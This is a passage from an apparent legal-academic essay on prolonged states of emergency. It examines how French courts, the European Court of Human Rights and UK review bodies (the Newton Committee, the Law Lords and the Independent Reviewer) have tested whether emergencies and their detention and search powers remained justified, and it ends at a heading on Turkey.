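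The authorities took about 10,000 measures in those two years, including more than 4,400 searches, 754 house arrests and 656 orders banning people from particular areas. In February 2016 the national human rights commission, the CNCDH, criticised some of the searches as disproportionate. About a hundred officers had searched a mosque in Brest at 3.20 a.m., reportedly without arresting anyone, and police had searched an organic farm in the Périgord.

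People who challenged a measure had a reasonable chance of success. In *Le juge administratif et les mesures d'application de l'état d'urgence* (2016), the administrative court of Châlons-en-Champagne reported that judges had suspended 17 per cent of the contested measures in urgent proceedings and annulled 36 per cent of those that went to a full judgment. The administration withdrew another 15 per cent before the hearing. But people challenged fewer than 1 per cent of searches and perhaps 5 per cent of house arrests. A search is over before any judge can stop it, and a search that finds nothing is not illegal for that reason, so a lawsuit offers little beyond possible compensation.

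In December 2015 the Conseil d'État told judges to check that each measure was suitable, necessary and proportionate. Researchers at Paris Nanterre University collected 775 rulings made up to January 2017 and found that many judges applied a weaker test. Almost half of the rulings referred explicitly to unsigned intelligence memos, and applicants often had to disprove them. In one case a prefect, the state's local representative, ordered a search of a cinema in northern France, essentially because its manager had converted to Islam, prayed at the local mosque and wore a beard and a djellaba. A court annulled the order a year later.

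The Constitutional Council reviewed the 1955 statute through priority questions of constitutionality (QPCs), and found provisions unconstitutional in nine of them. In February 2016, for example, it struck down the power to copy computer data during a search without a judge's permission. In July, Parliament responded by requiring officials to get a judge's authorisation before using seized data, and courts received seventy requests for authorisation within a few months. But the Council usually postponed the effect of its rulings, so unconstitutional provisions stayed in force for months and the people who had brought the cases did not benefit.

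None of these rulings ended the emergency, and one gave officials reasons unrelated to terrorism to want it to continue. Shortly before the Paris climate conference of late 2015, the interior minister put several climate activists under house arrest, though nobody suspected them of terrorism. Seven of these cases reached the Conseil d'État, according to *Le Conseil d'État examine la légalité des assignations à résidence* (2015). On 11 December the court held that the threat a person posed did not have to be connected with the danger that had led to the emergency. It reasoned that the police were stretched by the terrorist threat and could not also secure demonstrations. Prefects later used the 1955 powers to clear parts of the migrant camp in Calais and to keep football supporters away from matches.

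### The security law of 2017

On 30 October 2017, two days before the emergency ended, Parliament passed a law on internal security and terrorism, known as the SILT Act. It put versions of the main emergency powers into ordinary law, including security zones, restrictions on where a person can live and travel, searches, and the closure of places of worship.

The government argued that terrorism had become a permanent threat, so the powers to prevent it could not depend on a state of emergency, which was supposed to be temporary. Supporters of the law also argued that court review had worked well during the emergency. The new powers were narrower than the emergency ones, since home searches now needed a judge's authorisation in advance and the authorities could use the powers only to prevent terrorism. The Constitutional Council relied on the restriction to terrorism in the official commentary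 on its ruling on the law in 2018. It denied that Parliament had simply copied the emergency measures into ordinary law, but conceded that the new measures were special rules that departed from ordinary police rules.

Critics argued that the new law in effect continued the emergency. Hennette-Vauchez calls France a textbook example of exceptional powers becoming normal. She argues that French criminal law already allowed the authorities to prosecute people for planning terrorism, and that the new measures restrict people without the safeguards of a criminal investigation. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, the United Nations special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, said that the law created "a de facto state of qualified emergency".

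The 2017 law is limited to terrorism, so prefects cannot use it against climate activists or football supporters. This resolves one serious complaint about the emergency, but not the objection to how long the powers last. During the emergency there were at least weak checks on whether the danger remained. The government had to return to Parliament every few months and claim that it did, and an association could ask a judge whether this was true. Under the 2017 law the powers no longer depend on a declared emergency. The main ones were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them and then made them permanent in 2021, so the government no longer has to ask for their renewal. Laur notes that when the Constitutional Council reviewed parts of the law in 2018, it did not examine whether the terrorist threat existed or how serious it was. The 1955 statute also remains available,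 and after further attacks some legislators called on the government to declare a new emergency under it.

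## The European Court of Human Rights and long emergencies

On 24 November 2015, eleven days after the Paris attacks, France notified the Council of Europe that its emergency measures might depart from the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention is a treaty that binds every member of the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union. Article 15 lets a state suspend some of its Convention duties in an emergency, which is called derogation. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg may then decide whether the emergency is real and whether the measures are necessary. The Court can find that an emergency no longer justifies a derogation, but it has been very reluctant to do so, most clearly over Northern Ireland.

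### What Article 15 requires

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) sets out three conditions for a valid derogation:

1. There must be a war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation".
2. The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires.
3. The measures must be consistent with the state's other obligations under international law.

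A state cannot suspend certain rights, even in an emergency. These include the right to life, except for deaths that result from lawful acts of war, and the bans on torture and other ill-treatment, on slavery and servitude, and on punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time. Later protocols add the abolition of the death penalty and the rule against trying someone twice for the same offence. In 1971, the British authorities used five interrogation techniques on detainees in Northern Ireland. The Court found the techniques to be inhuman treatment, which no derogation can permit (Wallace, 2020, *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*).

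A state that derogates must keep the Secretary General of the Council of Europe fully informed of its measures and the reasons for them. It must also inform the Secretary General when the measures have ended and it is applying the Convention in full again. The Secretary General passes this information to the other member states. Without an official and public notice of derogation, the state cannot rely on Article 15. The Court accepted a twelve-day delay in giving notice in one case. The European Commission of Human Rights, which used to examine complaints before they reached the Court, found a delay of three or four months too long. In practice, late notice often has no consequences. Wallace found that the United Kingdom took almost eight years to report measures on the Isle of Man.

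Once a government sends notice ending a derogation, the Convention applies in full to anything the state does afterwards. But the government using the emergency powers decides when to send that notice.

### *Lawless*, *Ireland* and the margin of appreciation

The Court first defined a public emergency in *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), a case about detention without trial. Ireland had derogated in 1957 because of paramilitary activity. The Court held that a public emergency is an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community". The Commission later added that the crisis must be actual or imminent, and that the restrictions the Convention allows in normal times must be plainly inadequate. A crisis in one region can be enough, as the Court accepted for Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey. The definition includes no time limit.

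In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the Court explained why it usually accepts a government's view that an emergency exists. It reasoned that national authorities are better placed than an international judge to decide whether there is an emergency and what measures it requires, because they are in "direct and continuous contact with the pressing needs of the moment". The Court leaves them a wide margin of appreciation but keeps the power to decide whether they have gone too far.

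This argument, like the case for restraint by national judges, weakens once the first urgency has passed. Yet the Court has repeated it almost word for word in cases about emergencies that had lasted many years.

### Why the Court rarely finds that an emergency is over

By September 2020, states had derogated from the Convention 45 times, according to Wallace. The emergency measures lasted about four years on average. Many derogations were much shorter, such as Georgia's ten-day derogation after an attempted coup. The longest was the United Kingdom's first derogation over Northern Ireland, which covered measures that lasted more than thirty years.

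The Court has never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary. It confirmed this in 2009 in *A and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case about detention after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and cited Northern Ireland as proof that an emergency can last many years. The length of an emergency can affect whether emergency measures are proportionate, but the Court has set no point at which a government must produce stronger evidence of the danger.

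The Court also judges the threat mainly on the facts known when the state derogated, though it may consider later information. A government does not have to wait for a disaster before derogating, because Article 15 is meant to let states prevent future harm. Relying mainly on those initial facts suits a new emergency better than one that has lasted for years.

Most cases come from individuals, who complain about what the state did to them on particular dates. They can argue that the emergency had ended by then, but the Court considers this only to decide whether the state violated their rights. Another state can bring a wider case, as Ireland did against the United Kingdom, but this is rare. The Court does not review derogations at fixed intervals, and it cannot start a case itself.

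The Court might not consider the emergency even when a case arises during a derogation. It first asks whether the measure is lawful under the ordinary rules of the Convention, and turns to Article 15 only if the measure breaches them. Ukraine first derogated in 2015 because of Russia's military intervention. In *Khlebik v. Ukraine* (2017), the Court did not assess whether the derogation covered the situation, because neither side had asked it to.

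Its rulings also come late. The Court took more than four years to rule on two detentions in Northern Ireland from January 1989, more than three years to rule on another from February 1998, and thirteen years to rule on a newspaper ban in Armenia from March 2008. In the last two cases, the derogation had ended before the Court ruled. A ruling against the government could have brought compensation and guided other courts, but the emergency was already over.

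### *Brannigan and McBride*

Under British anti-terrorism law, the police could hold a suspect for 48 hours, and a minister could extend this by up to five days without involving a judge. The United Kingdom withdrew its derogation over Northern Ireland in August 1984 because it believed this power was compatible with the Convention. In November 1988, in *Brogan and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the Court held that even four days and six hours was too long to hold someone without bringing them before a judge. The government derogated again less than a month later rather than shorten the detentions.

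In *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights considered the detention of two men whom the police arrested in January 1989. The police held Peter Brannigan for more than six and a half days, questioning him 43 times, and Patrick McBride for more than four days. Neither man saw a judge during his detention. The men argued that the United Kingdom's derogation was only a way to avoid the consequences of *Brogan*.

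The applicants did not deny that there was an emergency, but three human rights organisations, including Liberty, did so in written submissions. The organisations argued that the government could derogate again only if the situation had worsened since 1984, and that its margin of appreciation should narrow as an emergency became more permanent.

The Court had no doubt that there was an emergency, and it declined to compare conditions in 1984 and 1988. It said that withdrawing a derogation was in principle for the state to decide, and that the government had withdrawn the earlier one in 1984 for reasons other than a belief that the emergency was over. This is a fair reading of the withdrawal. But a state's freedom to withdraw a derogation early does not imply that it may keep one for as long as it likes, and the Court did not say when a state must withdraw one.

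The main dispute was about the lack of a judge. The government argued that it could not show suspects the intelligence against them, and that judges who extended detentions in secret would seem to be part of the police investigation. The applicants replied that courts in Northern Ireland already handled confidential information, for example in bail hearings. According to the government's figures for 1990, the police eventually charged about 67 per cent of the 45 people they held for more than five days, but only 17 per cent of those they held for two days or less. These figures suggest that some investigations needed time, though they do not show that a judge could not have authorised the extra days.

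Statewatch's *PTA Ruling* (1993) reported that the Court upheld the derogation by 22 votes to 4. The Court accepted that the derogation was a genuine response to the emergency because the government had considered the power necessary since 1974. It also read Article 15 as requiring the state to conduct "permanent review of the need for emergency measures", but did not say who should carry out the review or how often. Judge Pettiti wrote in his dissent, excerpted on the legal research site Lexploria, that the need for the derogation remained open to constant scrutiny.

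### *Marshall*: an argument that the emergency was over

Gary Marshall argued that the emergency in Northern Ireland was effectively over by February 1998, a point Brannigan and McBride had not raised. Soldiers and a police officer had arrested him there that month under the same power. The police held him for just over six days without bringing him before a judge, then released him without charge. He pointed out that the main paramilitary groups had declared ceasefires in 1994, the army had closed bases, and the police were using their emergency powers less. He argued that if the violence returned, the government could respond to it then.

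The European Court of Human Rights' *Marshall v. the United Kingdom* (2001) gives official figures for deaths caused by the conflict.

| Year | Deaths | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 62 | The police detain Brannigan and McBride |
| 1991 | 94 | |
| 1993 | 84 | The Court upholds the derogation |
| 1994 | 62 | The main paramilitary groups declare ceasefires |
| 1995 | 9 | A UN committee recommends ending the UN derogation |
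| 1996 | 15 | |
| 1997 | 22 | |
| 1998 | 55 | Marshall's detention in February; the Belfast Agreement in April |
| 1999 (to 3 June) | 6 | |

The figures partly support Marshall. In the three years before his arrest there were 46 deaths in total, fewer than in 1989 alone. But injuries had risen from 959 in 1989 to 1,237 in 1997, and there were thirteen murders and numerous bombings in the seven weeks before his arrest. A government could reasonably have feared that the ceasefires were breaking down.

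In *Marshall*, the Court said that it had to consider the case with "special vigilance" because almost nine years had passed since the earlier detentions. It then found that the recent killings were enough to confirm that there had been "no return to normality" since *Brannigan*, when it had last accepted that there was an emergency. This test was easier for the government to meet than the one in *Lawless*, which requires an exceptional crisis that threatens the life of the community. A society can be far from normal, with armed groups still able to kill, without facing such a crisis.

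The Court was no stricter about the measures. It held that the government's old reasons for not involving judges were still "relevant and sufficient". An independent reviewer, whom the government appointed to report on the legislation every year, had favoured giving judges a role but thought in early 1998 that this was not yet possible. Marshall complained that these annual reports paid little attention to whether the derogation was still needed. The Court was satisfied with the reports and with Parliament's yearly debates on renewing the law.

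All seven judges agreed that the application was "manifestly ill-founded", so the case did not go to a full judgment. One of them, Sir Nicolas Bratza, had represented the British government in *Brannigan*, but his vote did not affect the result. The government had withdrawn the derogation in February 2001, five months before the decision, and the Court cited the withdrawal as evidence that the authorities had kept the derogation under review.

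### Two findings that no emergency existed

The Court's guide describes two cases in which a government failed to establish that there was an emergency. In both cases, the finding was that no emergency had existed in the first place.

The first was the *Greek case*. Army officers seized power in Greece in April 1967 and derogated from the Convention. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against the new government and disputed in detail its claim that there was an emergency. In 1969 the Commission found that the evidence did not support that claim. Greece left the Council of Europe soon afterwards, and the military government stayed in power until 1974.

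The second finding came from the Court itself, in *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021). After a disputed presidential election in February 2008, tens of thousands of people protested in Yerevan, the Armenian capital. On 1 March the police cleared the main protest camp, and ten people died in the violence that followed. That night the president declared a twenty-day emergency in the city and restricted media reports on domestic affairs to official information. The unrest ended within hours, but security officers twice stopped an opposition newspaper from printing.

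The decree had silenced the newspaper, but its publisher could not get an Armenian court to consider the decree. The administrative court said that only the Constitutional Court could do so, and the Constitutional Court said that the publisher had no right to apply. The president, the government, a fifth of the members of parliament, the courts, the prosecutor general and the ombudsman did have the right to challenge the decree.

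The Court repeated that Armenia had a wide margin of appreciation. But it noted that no national court appeared to have examined whether the emergency was needed, and it examined the evidence itself. Most of the crowd had been peaceful, and small groups had committed the violence. The government had not shown that protesters had firearms or had caused any of the deaths. The Court accepted that the situation seriously threatened public order, but held that the government had not proved that it threatened the life of the nation.

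The guide notes that nobody disputed the existence of an emergency in several of the Northern Ireland cases, unlike in the *Greek case*. The scale of the danger better explains the different outcomes in *Marshall* and *Dareskizb*, since Marshall disputed the emergency and lost, while the Armenian publisher won without taking an explicit position on it. More than 3,000 people had died in Northern Ireland over three decades, whereas the unrest in Yerevan lasted less than a day. The Court also seems to have trusted British institutions more. In Armenia, the president had used the emergency to silence critics after an election in which he supported one side, and no court had checked him.

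*Dareskizb* could have raised the question of whether an emergency still existed, because the newspaper ban lasted more than two weeks after the streets became calm. But the Court found that there was never an emergency, so it did not need to decide when one would have ended.

### Stricter review as an emergency declines

The Court can take account of a declining danger without declaring the emergency over. *Baş v. Turkey* (2020) concerned a judge detained after the attempted coup of 2016, who had gone a year and two months without appearing before a court deciding on his detention. According to a summary on Lexploria, the Court accepted that the pressure on the courts in the first few months could justify a derogation from the right to appear. But this reason became weaker as the emergency "declined in intensity", even though it still existed. The Court therefore applied the test of necessity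 more strictly and unanimously found a violation.

The Commission had already written in *Brannigan* that an emergency can recede and that states must, if necessary, change their measures in response. But the Court did little to apply this idea in *Marshall*. If it had reviewed the measures as strictly as in *Baş*, it could have accepted that the emergency continued in 1998 while still requiring new reasons for refusing to involve a judge.

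The principle is useful because judges do not have to decide on which day an emergency ended. A government may have to give up its harshest measures first while keeping milder ones. But it can keep the emergency itself in force, along with any measure that nobody challenges in court.

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, also allows derogation when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but its written requirements are stricter than the European Convention's. Mariniello's *Prolonged emergency and derogation of human rights* explains that a state must immediately tell the other parties to the covenant which provisions it is suspending, whereas the Convention sets no deadline and does not require the state to list them. The state must also proclaim the emergency officially. General Comment 29, the 2001 guidance on Article 4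 from the committee that monitors the covenant, the Human Rights Committee, requires the measures to be "of an exceptional and temporary nature". The European Court has never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary or exceptional in this way. The committee can also question a state's emergency powers without waiting for a complaint. In 1995 it called the powers in Northern Ireland excessive and suggested that the United Kingdom should soon withdraw its derogation from the covenant. The government kept the powers, and in *Marshall* the Court found nothing in the committee's remarks to show that the government had broken the covenant by keeping them.

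### Sunset clauses, domestic review and deference

Legal scholars disagree about how to change this system. Mariniello wants the Court to examine claims of emergency more rigorously, because emergencies strengthen governments and weaken the national courts and parliaments that should restrain them. Sheeran (2013) agrees in *Reconceptualizing States of Emergency under International Human Rights Law* that international bodies are too deferential, but proposes that they stop ruling on whether an emergency exists and formally treat that as a political question for the government. Judges would consider how serious the danger was only when deciding whether the measures were proportionate.

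Sheeran argues that a court which almost always accepts the government's claim makes weak claims look lawful. After *Marshall*, for example, the government could cite the decision as confirmation that the emergency continued. A strict review of the measures might also have protected the newspaper in *Dareskizb*, because a ban on independent reporting is hard to justify even in a real crisis. But reviewing only the measures leaves the emergency itself in place, and no international judge would rule directly on whether it had ended.

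Others have proposed that the Court give an opinion on emergency measures before a state adopts them. Wallace doubts that governments would ask for one in a crisis. Measures that look reasonable on paper can also prove harsh in practice, and an early endorsement might discourage the people affected from complaining.

Wallace would instead amend Article 15 to require "sunset clauses", which end emergency measures on a fixed date, and independent review in each country. A parliamentary committee or an appointed reviewer would examine both the danger and the measures, and the Strasbourg court would check that this review was adequate. This fits the reasoning behind the margin of appreciation. If national authorities know more than an international judge, a national reviewer with access to the evidence can better test the government's claims. The Court already gives some weight to domestic review,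 as its criticism of Armenia shows.

The proposal's weakness is that the United Kingdom already had much of what it would require. Each year, Parliament had to renew the law under which the police held Marshall, and an independent reviewer reported on it. Parliament always renewed it, and the derogation lasted more than twelve years. Requiring a reviewer and an expiry date would have changed little. It would have done more if the reviewer had also had to say each year whether the emergency still justified the derogation, and if the derogation had lapsed unless the reviewer said it did.

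## The United Kingdom after September 2001: a review committee and the courts

In November 2001, nine months after withdrawing its derogation over Northern Ireland, the United Kingdom prepared a new one because of al-Qaeda, so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Parliament agreed, but set up a committee that could make any part of the new law lapse unless both Houses debated its report. The committee and the country's highest court both condemned the detention power, but neither found that the emergency was over.

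### Indefinite detention under the 2001 Act

The government believed that some foreigners in Britain were supporting al-Qaeda. It could not deport them to countries where they risked torture, and it said it could not always prosecute them because much of the intelligence was unusable in court. British courts had held since 1984 that the state could detain a foreigner for deportation only for as long as it reasonably needed to carry out the deportation.

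Part 4 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 removed that limit. The home secretary could certify a foreigner whom he reasonably suspected of being an international terrorist and believed to be a risk to national security. The authorities could then detain that person indefinitely, unless he chose to leave for a country that would take him. They detained sixteen people, two of whom left, one for Morocco and one for France.

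The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) recounts how quickly the law passed. The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2001, and the House of Commons set aside three days to debate its 125 clauses. Two parliamentary committees complained about the speed.

The Act contained safeguards. Both Houses had to renew Part 4 every year, and it would expire in November 2006. Suspects could appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a tribunal of independent judges who could read secret intelligence. SIAC also had to review each certificate after six months and then every three months. But the government kept the power to decide when the emergency had ended. It promised in its notice of derogation to repeal the detention power if the emergency no longer existed "in the Government's assessment".

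### The Newton Committee

The House of Lords, Parliament's upper chamber, insisted on a further review before it would pass the bill. Sections 122 and 123 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* (2001) set out how it would work:

1. The home secretary had to appoint a committee to review the whole Act. He had to aim for at least seven members, all of them Privy Counsellors.
2. The committee had to report within two years, and the home secretary had to lay the report before Parliament.
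3. The report could name any provision of the Act.
4. A named provision would lapse six months after the home secretary laid the report, unless each House had by then held a debate on a motion considering it.

Privy Counsellors are formal advisers to the Crown, mostly senior politicians and judges. The home secretary, David Blunkett (2003), told Parliament that their status allowed the committee to take evidence from the intelligence agencies. Blunkett chose the members, but they did not defer to him. Lord Newton, a former Conservative minister, chaired the nine-member committee, which also included four Labour politicians, two Liberal Democrats, another former Conservative minister and a senior judge. Its conclusions were unanimous.

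The committee published its report, *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 Review* (2003), on 18 December 2003. In a debate recorded in Hansard (2004), Newton told the Lords that the committee had thought it prudent to assume that the threat might justify special legislation and would last for years. But the committee called for Parliament to urgently replace Part 4 with a law that would cover all terrorism, whatever the suspect's nationality, and would not require a derogation.

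The committee's main objection to Part 4 was that it did not match the threat. Nearly half of the people the authorities suspected of involvement in international terrorism were British, and Part 4 did not apply to them. Newton also questioned whether it was sensible to let a dangerous suspect leave for another country, since terrorists were attacking British people and property abroad, and asked why no other European state had needed to derogate. The committee suggested several measures that the government could combine, including allowing intercepted communications as evidence in court.

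The committee also found that the government had used the emergency to pass unrelated powers. In 2001 the Lords objected to clauses in a bill that would let the tax authorities pass confidential information to criminal investigators. The government withdrew the clauses, then put them into the anti-terrorism bill. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, the judge on the committee, reported that the Inland Revenue made nearly 20,000 disclosures in nine months of 2002, of which only 701 concerned terrorism.

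### How a debate kept the Act alive

The committee named the entire Act, because it thought this more sensible than picking out particular provisions. If either House had failed to debate the report by mid-June 2004, all fourteen parts would have lapsed, including many that the committee supported. This made a debate almost certain, but it also meant that Part 4 was under no greater threat of lapse than the rest of the Act.

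Blunkett responded on the day of publication. He was not convinced that the threat left him any alternative to continuing to use the detention powers, and he did not see how electronic tagging, which the committee had recommended, would protect the public. The government published its formal response on 25 February 2004, the day the Commons debated the report. Lord Lester, a Liberal Democrat peer, later asked why ministers had rejected most of the recommendations before the two Houses had debated them, according to a written answer in Hansard (2004).

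In that response the government said detaining British citizens in the same way would be "a very grave step" and that such "draconian powers" would be hard to justify. Baroness Hayman, a Labour member of the committee, replied in the Lords that powers too draconian for British citizens were also too draconian for foreigners who had nowhere else to go.

The Lords debated the report on 4 March, on a motion to "take note" of the committee's work. Because both Houses had now debated the report, the Act stayed in force. The government did not have to accept any of the recommendations, and neither House had to vote that any provision was still necessary. A stricter rule might not have changed the result, since both Houses also renewed Part 4 for another year that March.

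The committee could not follow up its report because it no longer existed by the time of the debate, and its four staff had left within three days of publication. Hayman had also noticed that its legal position was weak from the start because, as she read section 124, a minister could have abolished it by an order that took effect unless Parliament objected. She did not suspect Blunkett of planning this. Parliament repealed sections 122 and 123 in 2008, as the current text of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* (2001) records.

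The report had more influence in court. In December 2004, Lord Bingham cited the committee's reasons when he found the detention power disproportionate.

### *A and Others* in the House of Lords

The first detainees had challenged the derogation before SIAC, which ruled in July 2002. SIAC accepted that there was an emergency but held that the Act discriminated against foreigners. Three months later the Court of Appeal overturned the finding of discrimination, and the detainees appealed to the Law Lords, the judges in the House of Lords who then formed the country's highest court.

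Nine Law Lords gave judgment on 16 December 2004. By eight to one, they refused to overturn SIAC's finding that there was an emergency, though two of the eight, Lord Bingham and Lord Scott, hesitated considerably. Lord Hope distinguished between two kinds of emergency: an imminent attack, and the standing danger that al-Qaeda would attack without warning. The government had twice said that it had no intelligence of a specific threat, but he found ample evidence of the standing danger. He called it current, although the official statements he cited on the imminence of an attack were from October 2001 and March 2002.

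On this view, an emergency can last as long as a capable group wants to attack. Lord Hoffmann's stricter test, which required a threat to the nation's institutions or community, would have prevented such an open-ended emergency. In his dissent he wrote that the real threat to the life of the nation came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

The government argued that Parliament and ministers should also decide what response was necessary. Seven judges rejected this argument, with Lord Walker dissenting. Lord Bingham replied that Parliament itself had given courts the task in the Human Rights Act 1998, so it was not undemocratic for them to perform it.

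The majority then found that the detention power did not rationally address the threat:

- It left out British suspects, although intelligence suggested that more than a thousand people from the United Kingdom had attended training camps in Afghanistan in five years.
- It let foreign suspects leave the country and continue their activities abroad, perhaps as close as France.
- Its wording was broad enough to cover people linked to groups outside the scope of the derogation.

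Lord Bingham also saw evidence that milder measures could work. In April 2004, SIAC had released one detainee on bail because detention had made him seriously mentally ill. He had to stay at home, wear an electronic tag and telephone a security company five times a day. Lord Bingham found it hard to see why similar conditions would not restrain other suspects.

The majority held that the power was discriminatory as well as disproportionate. If the power's purpose was security, a foreigner who could not be deported was in the same position as a British suspect. The United Kingdom had not derogated from the Convention's ban on discrimination, so it could not rely on the emergency to justify the discrimination.

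The court quashed the derogation order but could not strike down the Act. Under the Human Rights Act, judges can only declare a statute incompatible with the Convention, and the declaration does not bind the government. The remaining detainees stayed in custody. In January 2005, eleven people the government had detained applied to the European Court of Human Rights.

### The Strasbourg judgment

In this case the British government asked the European Court of Human Rights to disagree with the UK's highest court, which governments rarely do. On 19 February 2009 the Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, held that in such disputes it would depart from the national court's conclusions only if that court had misinterpreted or misapplied Article 15 or the Strasbourg case law, or had reached a conclusion that was "manifestly unreasonable".

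The Court applied this rule to both parts of the Law Lords' ruling. It agreed that there had been an emergency, though it found it striking that no other member state had derogated over al-Qaeda. It also agreed that the detentions were disproportionate because they discriminated unjustifiably against foreigners.

The government had argued that the Law Lords should have given ministers a wider margin of appreciation. The European Court of Human Rights answered that the margin governs its own relations with national authorities and cannot apply in the same way between a country's courts and its government. National judges may therefore examine emergency measures more strictly than the European Court would, and the new rule protects their findings even when their own government challenges them.

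Under this rule, however, Strasbourg will probably accept a weak claim of emergency if national judges have accepted it. In *A and Others*, four courts accepted that an emergency existed, but only SIAC had read the secret evidence for it.

| Court | Was there an emergency? | Could the state detain only foreigners? | Did it read the secret evidence on the emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIAC, July 2002 | Yes | No | Yes |
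| Court of Appeal, October 2002 | SIAC was entitled to say so | Yes | No |
| Law Lords, December 2004 | Yes, by eight to one | No | No |
| Strasbourg, February 2009 | Yes | No | No |

SIAC considered the threat again when it reviewed individual certificates. In July 2004 it found that extremists linked to al-Qaeda still posed a direct threat to the country. But in those reviews it had to decide whether to maintain a certificate, and it did not reconsider the derogation.

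### Secret evidence and the judges' confidence

When a detainee appealed to SIAC, the home secretary first served an "open" statement with the evidence he was willing to disclose. The solicitor-general, a government law officer, appointed a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate, who could discuss this statement with the detainee. SIAC and the special advocate then received the "closed" material. After that, the special advocate needed SIAC's permission to communicate with the detainee or his lawyers, but could question witnesses and argue for the detainee in closed hearings. SIAC gave an open judgment and a closed one, which the detainee could not read.

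SIAC said that the open evidence was sufficient to show that an emergency existed, and that the closed evidence confirmed it. The individual cases depended far more on closed evidence. SIAC called the open evidence against one Tunisian man "not at all substantial" and acknowledged that he was at a real disadvantage because he did not know whom he was supposed to have met, but it upheld his certificate on mainly closed material. The legal test also favoured the government, which needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion. SIAC said this standard fell some way short of proof even on the balance of probabilities. It eventually cancelled one of the sixteen certificates.

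One case suggests how much disclosure could matter. The government first claimed that all of a detainee's fundraising was for terrorism. He knew of this allegation, so he could produce evidence of genuine charitable work, and the government conceded that some of the money had gone to that work. SIAC still upheld the certificate, relying partly on closed material that he could not answer.

Access to the intelligence made SIAC more confident that there was an emergency and that most of the certificates were justified, but SIAC did not accept everything the government said. After seeing both kinds of evidence, it found "beyond argument" that the threat was not confined to foreigners, and the Law Lords based their ruling on this finding.

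The Law Lords saw less evidence, because the attorney-general did not ask them to read the closed material. Lord Bingham inferred that it strengthened the public evidence without changing its essential character. Lord Scott and Lord Hoffmann mentioned the intelligence failures before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But Lord Hoffmann's dissent depended on the meaning of "emergency", so secret evidence of further plots would probably not have changed his mind.

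In 2009 the Strasbourg court accepted that some evidence could stay secret, but held that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to instruct the special advocate. For example, if the government alleged that he had attended a particular training camp between certain dates, he could offer an alibi without knowing who had informed on him. The procedure was unfair if the allegations disclosed to him were only general assertions and the secret evidence was decisive. The court found that four of the nine men whose complaints it examined had been unable to challenge the case against them effectively.

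This rule protects a person who disputes his own detention, since he knows where he was and whom he met. It would help much less in a dispute over whether an emergency continues, because a detainee is unlikely to know anything that could rebut an intelligence assessment of al-Qaeda's plans. A reviewer of that question needs its own access to the intelligence and the expertise to test it.

### Repeal and control orders

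At the end of January 2005, six weeks after the Law Lords' judgment, the government announced that it would repeal Part 4. The judgment did not bind ministers, but the detention power was due to lapse in mid-March unless both Houses renewed it. The annual renewal vote had been little obstacle in earlier years, but the government would now have had to ask Parliament to extend a power that the highest court had just found discriminatory.

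The authorities released the remaining detainees on 10 and 11 March 2005 and immediately placed them under control orders, which the new Prevention of Terrorism Act allowed. A control order restricted what a suspect could do without holding him in prison, and it could apply to people of any nationality. The government had thus adopted two of the Newton Committee's main recommendations, fifteen months after the report. It withdrew the derogation on 16 March. In August it began new deportation proceedings against seven of the men, relying on negotiations with Algeria and Jordan for assurances that the men would not be ill-treated. It had begun those negotiations only in late 2003, about two years after the first detentions.

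The derogation ended when the government gave up the power that required it, without any finding that the danger had passed. Less than four months later, bombers attacked London. As in France in 2017, the government had ended the formal emergency but kept restrictions on suspects.

Control orders also continued the use of secret evidence. In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that a hearing could be fair even if the suspect learned very little of the case against him. The Law Gazette's *Closed material* reports the appeal, which nine Law Lords decided on 10 June 2009, four months after the Strasbourg judgment. They applied that judgment's test and held that the suspects had not had a fair hearing.

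One former detainee had claimed £234,000 for more than three years in custody. The Strasbourg court awarded the former detainees much lower sums and accepted that the government had devised the scheme in good faith, as ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (2009) noted.

### The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation

The Newton Committee reported once, but the United Kingdom also has a permanent post for reviewing its terrorism laws, which succeeded the annual reviewers of the Northern Ireland years. David Anderson (2014), then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, said his main task was to report annually to the home secretary or the Treasury on how these laws operated. He saw his function as giving an informed and independent view, and said that anyone who expected him to torment the government or defend it would be disappointed.

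The limits of that task were already clear in 2004. Lord Carlile, the reviewer at the time, found that the home secretary had used the detention powers appropriately, although the Newton Committee had just called for their urgent replacement. The two conclusions are compatible because Carlile was reviewing how the powers operated, while the committee was considering whether the country should have them. Carlile regarded that question as one for the committee, and had taken it as "a basic tenet" of his work that special terrorism laws were necessary.

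The reviewer can still press the government to justify a power. *The Terrorism Acts in 2011* (2013), by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, made 22 recommendations. It also invited supporters of the police's powers at ports to produce evidence that the most controversial of those powers were necessary. Officers at ports could stop travellers without specific intelligence, compel them to answer questions and hold them for up to nine hours.

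Ministers can reject or ignore the reviewer's recommendations without any provision lapsing, so change can be slow. Anderson (2017), in *Shades of Internal Review*, recalled that in 2011 he had recommended consultation on fourteen aspects of the port powers and was still recording changes to them in 2016. One result was a cut in the maximum detention from nine hours to six. In 2015 Parliament gave the reviewer more laws to examine, including parts of the 2001 Act, but did not give him the Newton Committee's power to make a provision lapse unless Parliament debated it.

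## Turkey after the 2016 coup attempt: review by bodies under pressure

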